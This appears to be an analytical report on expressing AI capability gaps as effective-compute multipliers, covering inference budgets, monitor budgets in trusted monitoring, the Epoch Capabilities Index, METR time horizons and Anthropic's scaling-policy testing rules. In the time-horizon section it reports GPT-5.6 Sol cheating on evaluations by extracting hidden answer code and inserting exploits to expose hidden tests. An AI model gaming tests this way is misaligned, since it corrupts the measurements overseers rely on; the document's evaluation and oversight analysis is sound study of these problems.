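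McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most controlled study of large budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold and allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt (10 to 1,000 times the usual limits). They also included earlier results from two hacking benchmarks. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets in hacking, research mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line tasks. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate how far a new model is ahead of an old one.

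More tokens do not help agents indefinitely, though. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems that a program could score, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code. They compared each agent's progress with what it would gain by starting over many times and keeping the best attempt. If one player makes n independent attempts and another makes m, the first has the best attempt with probability n/(n + m). This is an Elo lead of 400·log₁₀(n/m), so repeated attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

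Several agents gained faster than this at first because they could build on their earlier work. In the combined results, all four were still improving at the largest budgets, but by less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At that stage, starting a new attempt is a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions and scored 264 points higher than with a single long session. Dividing them among ten short sessions was worse than either. The gain from a token budget therefore depends on how the agent spends it. As before, keeping the best attempt requires a way to score the attempts.

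### Equal tokens, equal cost or each system at its best

The simplest way to compare two systems is to give both the same number of tokens. AISI caps every model at 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI found that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate how long a task each model can handle.

A token cap can also hide the difference one wants to measure. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million, every model would have a success rate of zero, and there would be no gap to convert into a multiplier. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over a wide range of matched budgets and publishing the whole curve.

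Giving each system the same budget, in money or FLOP, is fairer to a small model, because each of its tokens uses less of that budget. This convention suits a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know which system will do more with it. For comparisons over time, FLOP is a better measure of the budget than money, because prices change quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary greatly.

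The third convention gives each system as much inference as it can use. This suits judging what a well-funded user could do with a model, but testers may never reach the point where more inference stops helping. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's cap of 100 million tokens. If the stronger system's score is still rising at the end of the test and the weaker one's isn't, the measured multiplier is a lower bound.

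An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose scores rise 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute and 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so r is 2. System A has 10 times the effective compute of system B when both use 100,000 tokens. A costs five times as much per token as B. B stops improving at 1 million tokens and A at 10 million.

| Convention | Tokens for A | Tokens for B | Multiplier |
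|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Equal cost | 100,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Each at its best | 10 million | 1 million | 32 |

All three multipliers use the same baseline curve, measured at 100,000 tokens. The last one requires extending that curve above A's score at that budget, so it needs either stronger baseline models or a warning about extrapolation.

### The monitor's budget

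In trusted monitoring, the developer sets the two budgets separately. A monitor that checks every output has to be cheap, so it may get far fewer tokens per decision than the monitored model uses for the work. For especially risky actions, the developer might allow it more. If B is the monitor and A the monitored model in the same example, the multiplier depends on both choices:

| Monitor's tokens per decision | A uses 100,000 tokens | A uses 10 million tokens |
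|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million or more | 3.2 | 32 |

Comparing the systems at equal tokens gives a multiplier of 10, which would be far too reassuring if the monitor has to make quick decisions about long tasks. Comparing them at equal cost assumes that developers spend as much on checking as on the work itself, which few would do for every output. Testing each system at its best assumes a budget the monitor may never receive. A safer comparison uses the monitor's actual budget and the largest budget anyone could give the monitored model, because a single high-budget run could be enough to cause serious harm. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that companies have reason to keep inference cheap in widely used products, while running much more capable versions of the same models internally or for a few users.

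Extra inference also may not close the gap. At the exchange rate in this example, B would need 100 times as many tokens as A to match it, but B stops improving at 1 million tokens. The two systems may also have different exchange rates. A model that writes code can often run tests and try again, while a monitor usually isn't told whether its suspicions were right. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without telling them whether their answers were correct, and this feedback helped most on expert questions and software engineering. The results without feedback are more relevant to a monitor, but only tests on actual monitoring can show whether more thinking helps it catch more.

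The budget should include what the monitor reads. Token limits for agents normally count input as well as output, so a monitor that reads a 10-million-token work session has used at least that many tokens before it starts to reason. A monitor that reads only the final code uses far fewer tokens but misses the rest of the session.

A developer can reduce the compute needed for each decision by training a smaller monitor on more text than is compute-optimal. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that up to about 16 times more training compute can cut a language model's inference compute about fivefold without changing its performance. The smaller monitor would then have 16 times the raw training compute but the same effective compute, so comparing raw training compute would greatly understate the monitored model's lead.

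## Estimating the gap when training compute is not public

Outsiders can measure a developer's lead without knowing how much compute it used for training, because the multiplier formula uses only scores and a baseline curve. The baseline is difficult to build because leading developers rarely publish training compute for their models, so outsiders have to use older and smaller model families, such as Meta's openly released Llama models. Few single tests suit both these families and the strongest systems, so outsiders also need a scale that covers both and an estimate of how much compute each step on the scale represents.

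### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates it from 41 benchmarks using the method that Ho and colleagues developed in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The method gives each model a capability x and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − d))).

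This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As capability increases from 140 to 150 on the index, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

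Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and C both have scores on another, the first gives the distance from A to B and the second gives the distance from B to C. Adding them gives the distance from A to C. In practice, a computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

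The index's scale is arbitrary, because stretching or shifting it would fit the scores equally well. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute, so converting index points into compute requires further evidence.

The scores are also uncertain. In one of Epoch AI's tables, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5, but with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the two fixed points on the scale. Scores can change when Epoch AI adds data on other models and refits the index.

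A single number does not show how a model's ability varies between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. The software engineering index is more relevant than the general one for a monitor that reads code.

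### What an index point is worth in compute

To convert points into compute, one needs to know how many points a fixed training method gains from each tenfold increase in training compute. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of compute:

x = k ln C + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the training method. The curve is log-linear, so the multiplier is

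M = e^((x_A − x_B)/k).

They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, with four models in each. On their paper's scale, which differs from the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 index points, so one unit is worth about 24 points. The table below converts their values of k and applies them to the 17-point gap between GPT-5, at 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI put at 167 in September 2026.

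| Baseline family | k | Index points per tenfold increase in compute | Multiplier for 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9.9 | 53 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 380 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 9.2 | 70 |

The choice of model family changes the multiplier tenfold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the multiplier would be between 36 and 53. All four figures assume that the slope for Llama models also holds for much stronger systems, and that the index has kept the proportions of the 2025 scale through later refits.

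Using the average slope, a three-point error in one model's index score changes the multiplier by a factor of about 2. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore have equal effective compute, or either could have about twice as much as the other. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, a factor of only about 3 in effective compute.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra using growth rates

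A second method uses time. If the best models gain v index points a year while effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, a gap of n points corresponds to n/v years of progress, and the multiplier is

M = G^(n/v).

G combines the growth of training compute with improvements in methods. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. For methods, Ho and colleagues subtracted k ln C from the capability of each leading model to find b, which rose by 0.297 a year. This is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Multiplying the two rates gives G = 5 × 6 = 30.

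The best models have gained about 15 index points a year since April 2024. At that pace, 17 points take about 1.13 years, and the multiplier is

30^(17/15) ≈ 47.

This calculation is illustrative. It relies on several assumptions:

- GPT-6 Astra gained its lead through the same mix of extra compute and better methods as leading models in general.
- The three rates describe the same models over the same period, and stayed constant.
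- Better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lacked the data to test it, and the evidence on scale-dependent gains suggests it is wrong for some important improvements.

Ho and colleagues' range for efficiency runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. Putting these limits into the formula gives a multiplier between about 6 and 500:

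| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Multiplier for 17 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5x | 6 |
| 6x | 30x | 47 |
| 50x | 250x | 520 |

The low end is hard to believe. If efficiency didn't improve at all, a fivefold increase in compute would have to account for all 15 points a year, so each tenfold increase would be worth about 21 points. None of the Llama families gained more than 11 points per tenfold increase. The high end requires about 6, which is close to the LLaMA 3.1 value. The plausible range is therefore closer to the direct conversion's range of about 36 to 380.

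The agreement between the central estimates of 47 and 70 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sixfold efficiency gain was calculated with the Llama slope. Most of the remaining difference comes from combining rates from different periods. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, gaining 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow 42-fold a year, not 30-fold. In Ho and colleagues' data, the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, so an efficiency rate averaged over a longer period is probably too low for recent models.

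The fivefold growth rate is also questionable because it describes the largest training runs, which haven't always produced the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. If 1.6 replaces 5 in the formula, the efficiency gain of 6 also needs to be reconsidered, because better methods must have contributed more than that if compute grew so slowly while scores kept rising by 15 points a year. Leaving the gain at 6 would give a misleading multiplier of about 13.

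The same mistake is easy to make when progress speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi summarises the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If someone updates the worked example by doubling v to 30 points a year but leaves G at 30, the multiplier falls from 47 to 7, even though GPT-6 Astra's lead in index points is unchanged. If the value of compute in index points hasn't changed either, a pace of 30 points a year requires G to rise to 30², or 900, and the multiplier is 47 again. The direct conversion is the better method for a gap already measured in index points, because it doesn't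 use the pace of progress.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have since overtaken GPT-6 Astra and are now at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026. Each index point beyond 167 multiplies the estimated lead over GPT-5 by about 1.25 using the growth rates, or 1.28 using the average Llama slope. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but this gain can't be used in the calculation because it is measured in percentage points on a single benchmark rather than index points.

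According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party profile of the organisation of that name, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure a capability gap.

### Why raw compute misleads

An outsider might try to avoid the index by estimating raw training compute from a company's chips and spending. GPT-5 shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI believes OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so the ratio of raw compute is below 1 and would put the newer model behind. On Ho and colleagues' scale, however, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The average Llama slope converts this gap of 0.56 units into a multiplier of

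e^(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28.

The three Llama families give multipliers from 16 to about 110. Reasoning training can account for much of this gap, since the earlier estimate put its benefit at about a factor of 10. The GPT-5 score comes from its high reasoning setting, so the multiplier includes the effect of longer answers as well as better training.

Applying the new reasoning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more high-quality data. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used a smaller model because competition left it too little time for this. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale the new methods, so extrapolating the fall in raw compute would also have produced a poor forecast.

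Training compute is also hard to define. As with DistilBERT, it is unclear whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that writes training text for it. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 counts only the final training run. Including experiments could reverse the result, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

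### Months of lag

People often describe a gap by how long one developer takes to catch up with another. Suppose the best open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download it, matches what the best closed model could do four months earlier. At 15 index points a year, it is 5 points behind. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, the closed model's multiplier over it is

30^(4/12) ≈ 3.

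The limits on the efficiency estimate give a range of 1.7 to 6.3. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If they do, the real lag of open-weight models is longer than the index shows.

A lag in months is easy to understand and needs no baseline curve, but the capability gap it represents depends on the pace of progress. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year, the same four-month lag would represent 10 points, and the multiplier would rise from about 3 to about 10. Lag also cannot be measured for the leading model, because no earlier model matched it. Its lead can only be estimated by extrapolating the trend, or measured once others catch up.

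### Time horizons near the limit of the test

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Human testers first attempt each task, and the time they spend on it is used as a measure of its difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. An increase in time horizon from one hour to two is easier to picture than a rise of 5 points on an index.

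The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85. For comparison, the median was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, so a doubling takes about 4.5 index points, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the index was about 5. Combining this slope with the average Llama slope gives a conversion from horizons h to compute:

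M = (h_A / h_B)^(1/(3.69 × 0.168)) ≈ (h_A / h_B)^1.6.

Each doubling of the time horizon therefore corresponds to roughly three times the training compute. The conversion is rough because it depends on two fitted lines, and both may be wrong for models stronger than the ones used to fit them.

Time horizons become unreliable when a model can complete nearly all the tasks, because there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. METR (2026) ran into this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's frequent cheating made the problem worse. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

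| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the second interval is so wide. With the conversion above, moving from the first row to the second multiplies the model's estimated effective compute by about 19, and moving from the first to the third multiplies it by more than 160, even though the model is the same in all three rows. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

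In November 2026, METR released a new version of its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The results also depend on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on programming tasks with automatic checks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that requires judgment.

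### Choosing a unit

METR has also piloted a measure based on human working time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Like effective compute, this measure compares the inputs needed to reach the same performance, but the input is hours of human work instead of training operations. It directly measures how much more useful one model is to a person, but only on the chosen task, and 1.8 is not a ratio of training compute.

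| Unit | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Index points | One number describes a model's ability | The model is unusually good or bad at the skill in question |
| Months of lag | Progress continues at a steady pace | Progress speeds up or slows down |
| Time horizon | Tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI | The model completes nearly every task, or cheats |
| Human working time | The chosen task resembles the work of interest | People use the models for something else |
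| Effective compute | The baseline slope holds for the strongest systems | Only old or small models have known training compute |

All these units can overstate how useful a model is in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticises forecasts that extend METR's time horizons, including those that use ECI scores. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Hong's results also suggest that these units can overstate usefulness. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its index.

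This evidence counts most strongly against treating a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI system. It matters less when comparing two models, because both may do worse on messy work and keep the same order. But the size of the gap could still change if one model's performance drops more than the other's, and we can't tell from the index whether this happens.

For two closed models, the difference in index points is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the gap. Converting it to a compute multiplier requires an assumption about how much compute each point represents, so a quoted multiplier should come with the point difference, the assumed slope and the range from other plausible slopes. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5, this would be "17 index points, or about 70 times the effective compute at 9.2 points per tenfold increase, with a range of 36 to 380 across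 three Llama families".

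## How safety policies have used effective compute

Testing an AI model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities takes specialists weeks, so a company can't repeat it for every new version. It needs a quick way to tell when a model differs enough from the last one it tested that the old results no longer apply. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic used an effective-compute multiplier of 4 for this. A model that far ahead of the last one tested had to be tested again, but it might still be harmless.

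### Every fourfold increase, with a sixfold buffer

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made voluntary commitments about catastrophic risks. The policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to need stricter safeguards than those in place. To notice in time, it would test for the next level's capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

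Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques, and proposed to track it with a measure such as loss on a test set. Loss suits this purpose because it changes smoothly. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small modern Transformers, a 4x increase in effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 12%, and a 1% error in that loss changes the estimated multiplier by only about 11%. But a new tool or scaffold leaves the loss unchanged, so the policy also needed the three-month rule.

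The policy also included a safety buffer, a margin between the capability at which the tests trigger and the capability that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x. Suppose models become dangerous at effective compute D, so the tests trigger at D/6. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering them, and the next test comes when effective compute has quadrupled to 4D/6. The company then discovers the problem with a factor of 1.5 to spare. For a buffer B and a testing interval k, the remaining margin is

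B / k.

This margin has to cover the growth in effective compute during testing. Anthropic later aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. It estimated that effective compute at the frontier was growing 35x a year, or by a factor of about 1.3 a month, which just fits within the margin.

The buffer also has to cover any post-training enhancement invented after the test. If tests occur at every k-fold increase in effective compute and the enhancement is worth a factor g, the buffer must be at least k × g. With tests at every 4x, an enhancement worth 5x requires a 20x buffer, and one worth 20x requires an 80x buffer. Anthropic accounted for techniques that already existed. It planned to test with close to its best elicitation, and it counted a model as ASL-3 if post-training costing less than 1% of the original training could give it the dangerous capabilities. It also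 suggested that higher risk levels might call for tests at every 2x, or for a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

Turning a 6x buffer into a pass mark for a test is difficult. For autonomous capabilities, Anthropic set the mark at 50% of a list of tasks, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. It described 50% as a conservative choice that implements the buffer, but gave no calculation linking 50% to a factor of 6. Such a calculation would need a curve of task success against compute that extends to the dangerous level, and there were no models at that level to fit the curve to.

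In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

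The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reportedly called for testing at every 2x increase in effective compute, and the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework at every 6x. These intervals don't show which company was more cautious, because each company would measure effective compute against its own baseline. If one company's baseline curve has half the exponent of the other's, the same improvement counts as 4x at the first company and 2x at the second.

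### The 4x rule in version 2

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the 4x interval but extended the three-month rule to six months. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced the 6x buffer with informal forecasts, because the science of evaluations was too immature for anyone to know how large a buffer should be.

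Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, has the most detailed account of the rule. Anthropic would first make a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model was ahead by 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
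- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing. Each model was compared with the last one tested comprehensively, not its immediate predecessor, so a series of small improvements could together trigger an assessment. For example, two successive 2.5x improvements would multiply to 6.25x, enough to require one.

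A footnote in Anthropic's policy defines an increase in effective compute the same way as the multiplier M, but only for pretrained models that have not yet had post-training. Anthropic planned to measure the increase on a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the measurement method an open research question and said it might later replace effective compute with a similar metric.

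A 4x difference in effective compute is harder to detect from task scores than from loss. On a log-linear curve that rises b points per tenfold increase in compute, a 4x increase adds 0.6 × b points. That is 12 points if b is 20, which is easy to see, but only 2.4 points if b is 4, which is about the size of the sampling error when comparing two models on a few hundred questions. The weights also matter, as they did for Minerva.

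Anthropic counted post-training progress in calendar time because it had no metric for it. But in the same document, it informally estimates that post-training enhancements are worth 3x a year. At that rate, six months of progress is worth 1.7x and reaching 4x would take about 15 months, so the six-month rule was stricter than the 4x rule. The six-month rule looks much weaker if a single enhancement can be worth more than 5x, as many were in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

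Version 2.2 also uses a multiplier of 1. Anthropic promised not to train a model with capabilities "comparable or greater" than those of a model requiring ASL-3 security until that security was in place, and defined "comparable or greater" as 1x or more in effective compute. Anthropic would monitor the new model during pretraining and pause if it reached the other model's level. This comparison is more robust than the 4x one because it doesn't depend on the shape of the baseline curve. On any curve that keeps rising, the model with the higher score has more effective compute, so the result depends only on the tests and their weights.

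The testing schedule drew criticism on a discussion forum. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the October 2024 revision, accepts testing every six months as adequate for now. It argues that once models are close to being dangerous and progress is faster, a test within the last six months will no longer be reassuring, and companies should test the final model before deploying it. But it concedes that testing before every deployment is costly, causes delays and encourages companies to rush. It also includes an objection that Anthropic's promise to make the preliminary assessment "routinely" is too loose, and a reply that the policy already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The objection seems right, because version 2.2 has no deadline for the preliminary assessment that starts the process.

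### How the rule disappeared

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the 4x rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If it releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports (the policy sets no numerical threshold), it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

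Anthropic gave reasons for the rewrite as a whole but not for dropping the 4x rule. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It also argued that one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards planned for higher levels alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed outside account of the changes by Williams and Freund, does not mention the testing interval.

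Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that rigid commitments can lead people to follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose. He also describes enormous pressure to judge that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause. These arguments apply only weakly to the 4x rule, since triggering it led to more testing, not a pause.

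A more likely explanation is that the rule no longer served a purpose. In version 2.2, it determined when Anthropic had to show again that a model was safely below a threshold. By early 2026, this was becoming hard to show. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. With regular reports on all deployed models, there is less need for a rule that triggers new assessments.

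### Doubling the rate of progress

The policy still uses effective compute, but now to measure the rate of AI progress. Anthropic wants to know when AI systems are dramatically speeding up AI research, which it expresses as a doubling of that rate. In version 2.2, it estimated that the effective compute of the most capable model grew about 35x a year from 2018 to 2024. This combined 4.2x from larger training runs, 2.8x from better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3x from post-training. Two years of progress in one year would then multiply effective compute by 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000x.

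Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, uses smaller numbers in its example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x a year. Doubling the rate of progress would make that about 81x a year, because growth compounds and doubling the rate squares the yearly multiplier. Going from 9x to 18x would raise the rate of progress by only about a third.

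A growth figure such as 81x is hard to interpret without the usual rate. If effective compute normally grows 35x a year, growth of 81x is about 1.24 times the usual pace on a log scale. Converting a change in pace into a growth factor also magnifies uncertainty, because the change acts as an exponent. METR's interval for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, would turn 9x a year into anything from about 17x to 729x. The ratio of the two rates is clearer, and it can be calculated directly from index points without converting them into compute.

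To cross the threshold in version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research is largely responsible and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI merely kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. It admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize".

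### Laws that count raw compute

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on raw training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. These thresholds help determine which models or developers have duties, while the 4x rule determined when a company had to repeat its tests. Laws and company policies can work together; Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

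Raw compute has practical advantages in law. A developer can calculate it from its chips and their running time, and can estimate it before training starts. A regulator can check the calculation without choosing a baseline, a set of tests or their weights. Effective compute depends on these choices, and a company that disliked the result could change any of them.

The drawback of a raw-compute threshold is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. If algorithms improve 2.8x a year, as Anthropic estimated, a model that needed 10²⁵ training operations can be matched with 3.6 × 10²⁴ a year later and about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. The later models would fall below the EU's threshold despite being just as capable. Raw compute would be an even worse guide to when a model needs retesting. A rule based on growth in raw compute would probably not have required new tests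 for GPT-5, despite its large lead over GPT-4.5 in effective compute.

### How often a 4x rule would trigger

If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, it takes

12 × ln k / ln G months

to grow by a factor of k. The table applies this to the three companies' intervals.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to 2x | Months to 4x | Months to 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x (Anthropic's example in version 3.4) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
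| 12x (Anthropic's estimate in version 2.2, without post-training) | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 30x (the rate from the previous section) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 81x (double the pace of 9x) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 900x (double the pace of 30x) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

At 30x a year, a 4x rule triggers about every five months, which is manageable if each round of testing takes one month. But version 2.2 defined effective compute for pretrained models, so the 12x row is the better guide to that version. At 12x a year, the 4x condition takes 6.7 months to trigger, so the six-month condition comes first. The 4x condition would have mattered only for a developer moving faster than the 2018 to 2024 average or making one large jump.

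Large jumps are common because companies train new models in separate runs. A run that uses the same method as the last tested model and ten times the compute passes 4x when it is about 40% complete. Testing at that point gives early warning, but the unfinished model has not had its full fine-tuning, and its performance may not yet reflect the compute spent on it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to fine-tune such models for testing and relied on the safety buffer to cover the remaining error.

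Outsiders could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to tell whether a company under a 4x rule had skipped several rounds of tests, but not whether it was slightly late with one. At the average Llama slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase, a 4x increase corresponds to about 5.5 points on the index, with a range of 4.0 to 6.6 across the three Llama families. GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would span about three testing intervals. But the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's score, about three points in either direction, is more than half of one interval.

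### Is the tripwire worth having?

The 4x rule takes little effort to apply. Once a company has a baseline curve, it can run automated tests on each saved copy of a model and call in specialists only when the result passes 4x. The company can also plan the testing before a training run starts. If managers would prefer to postpone the tests, employees can cite the written threshold.

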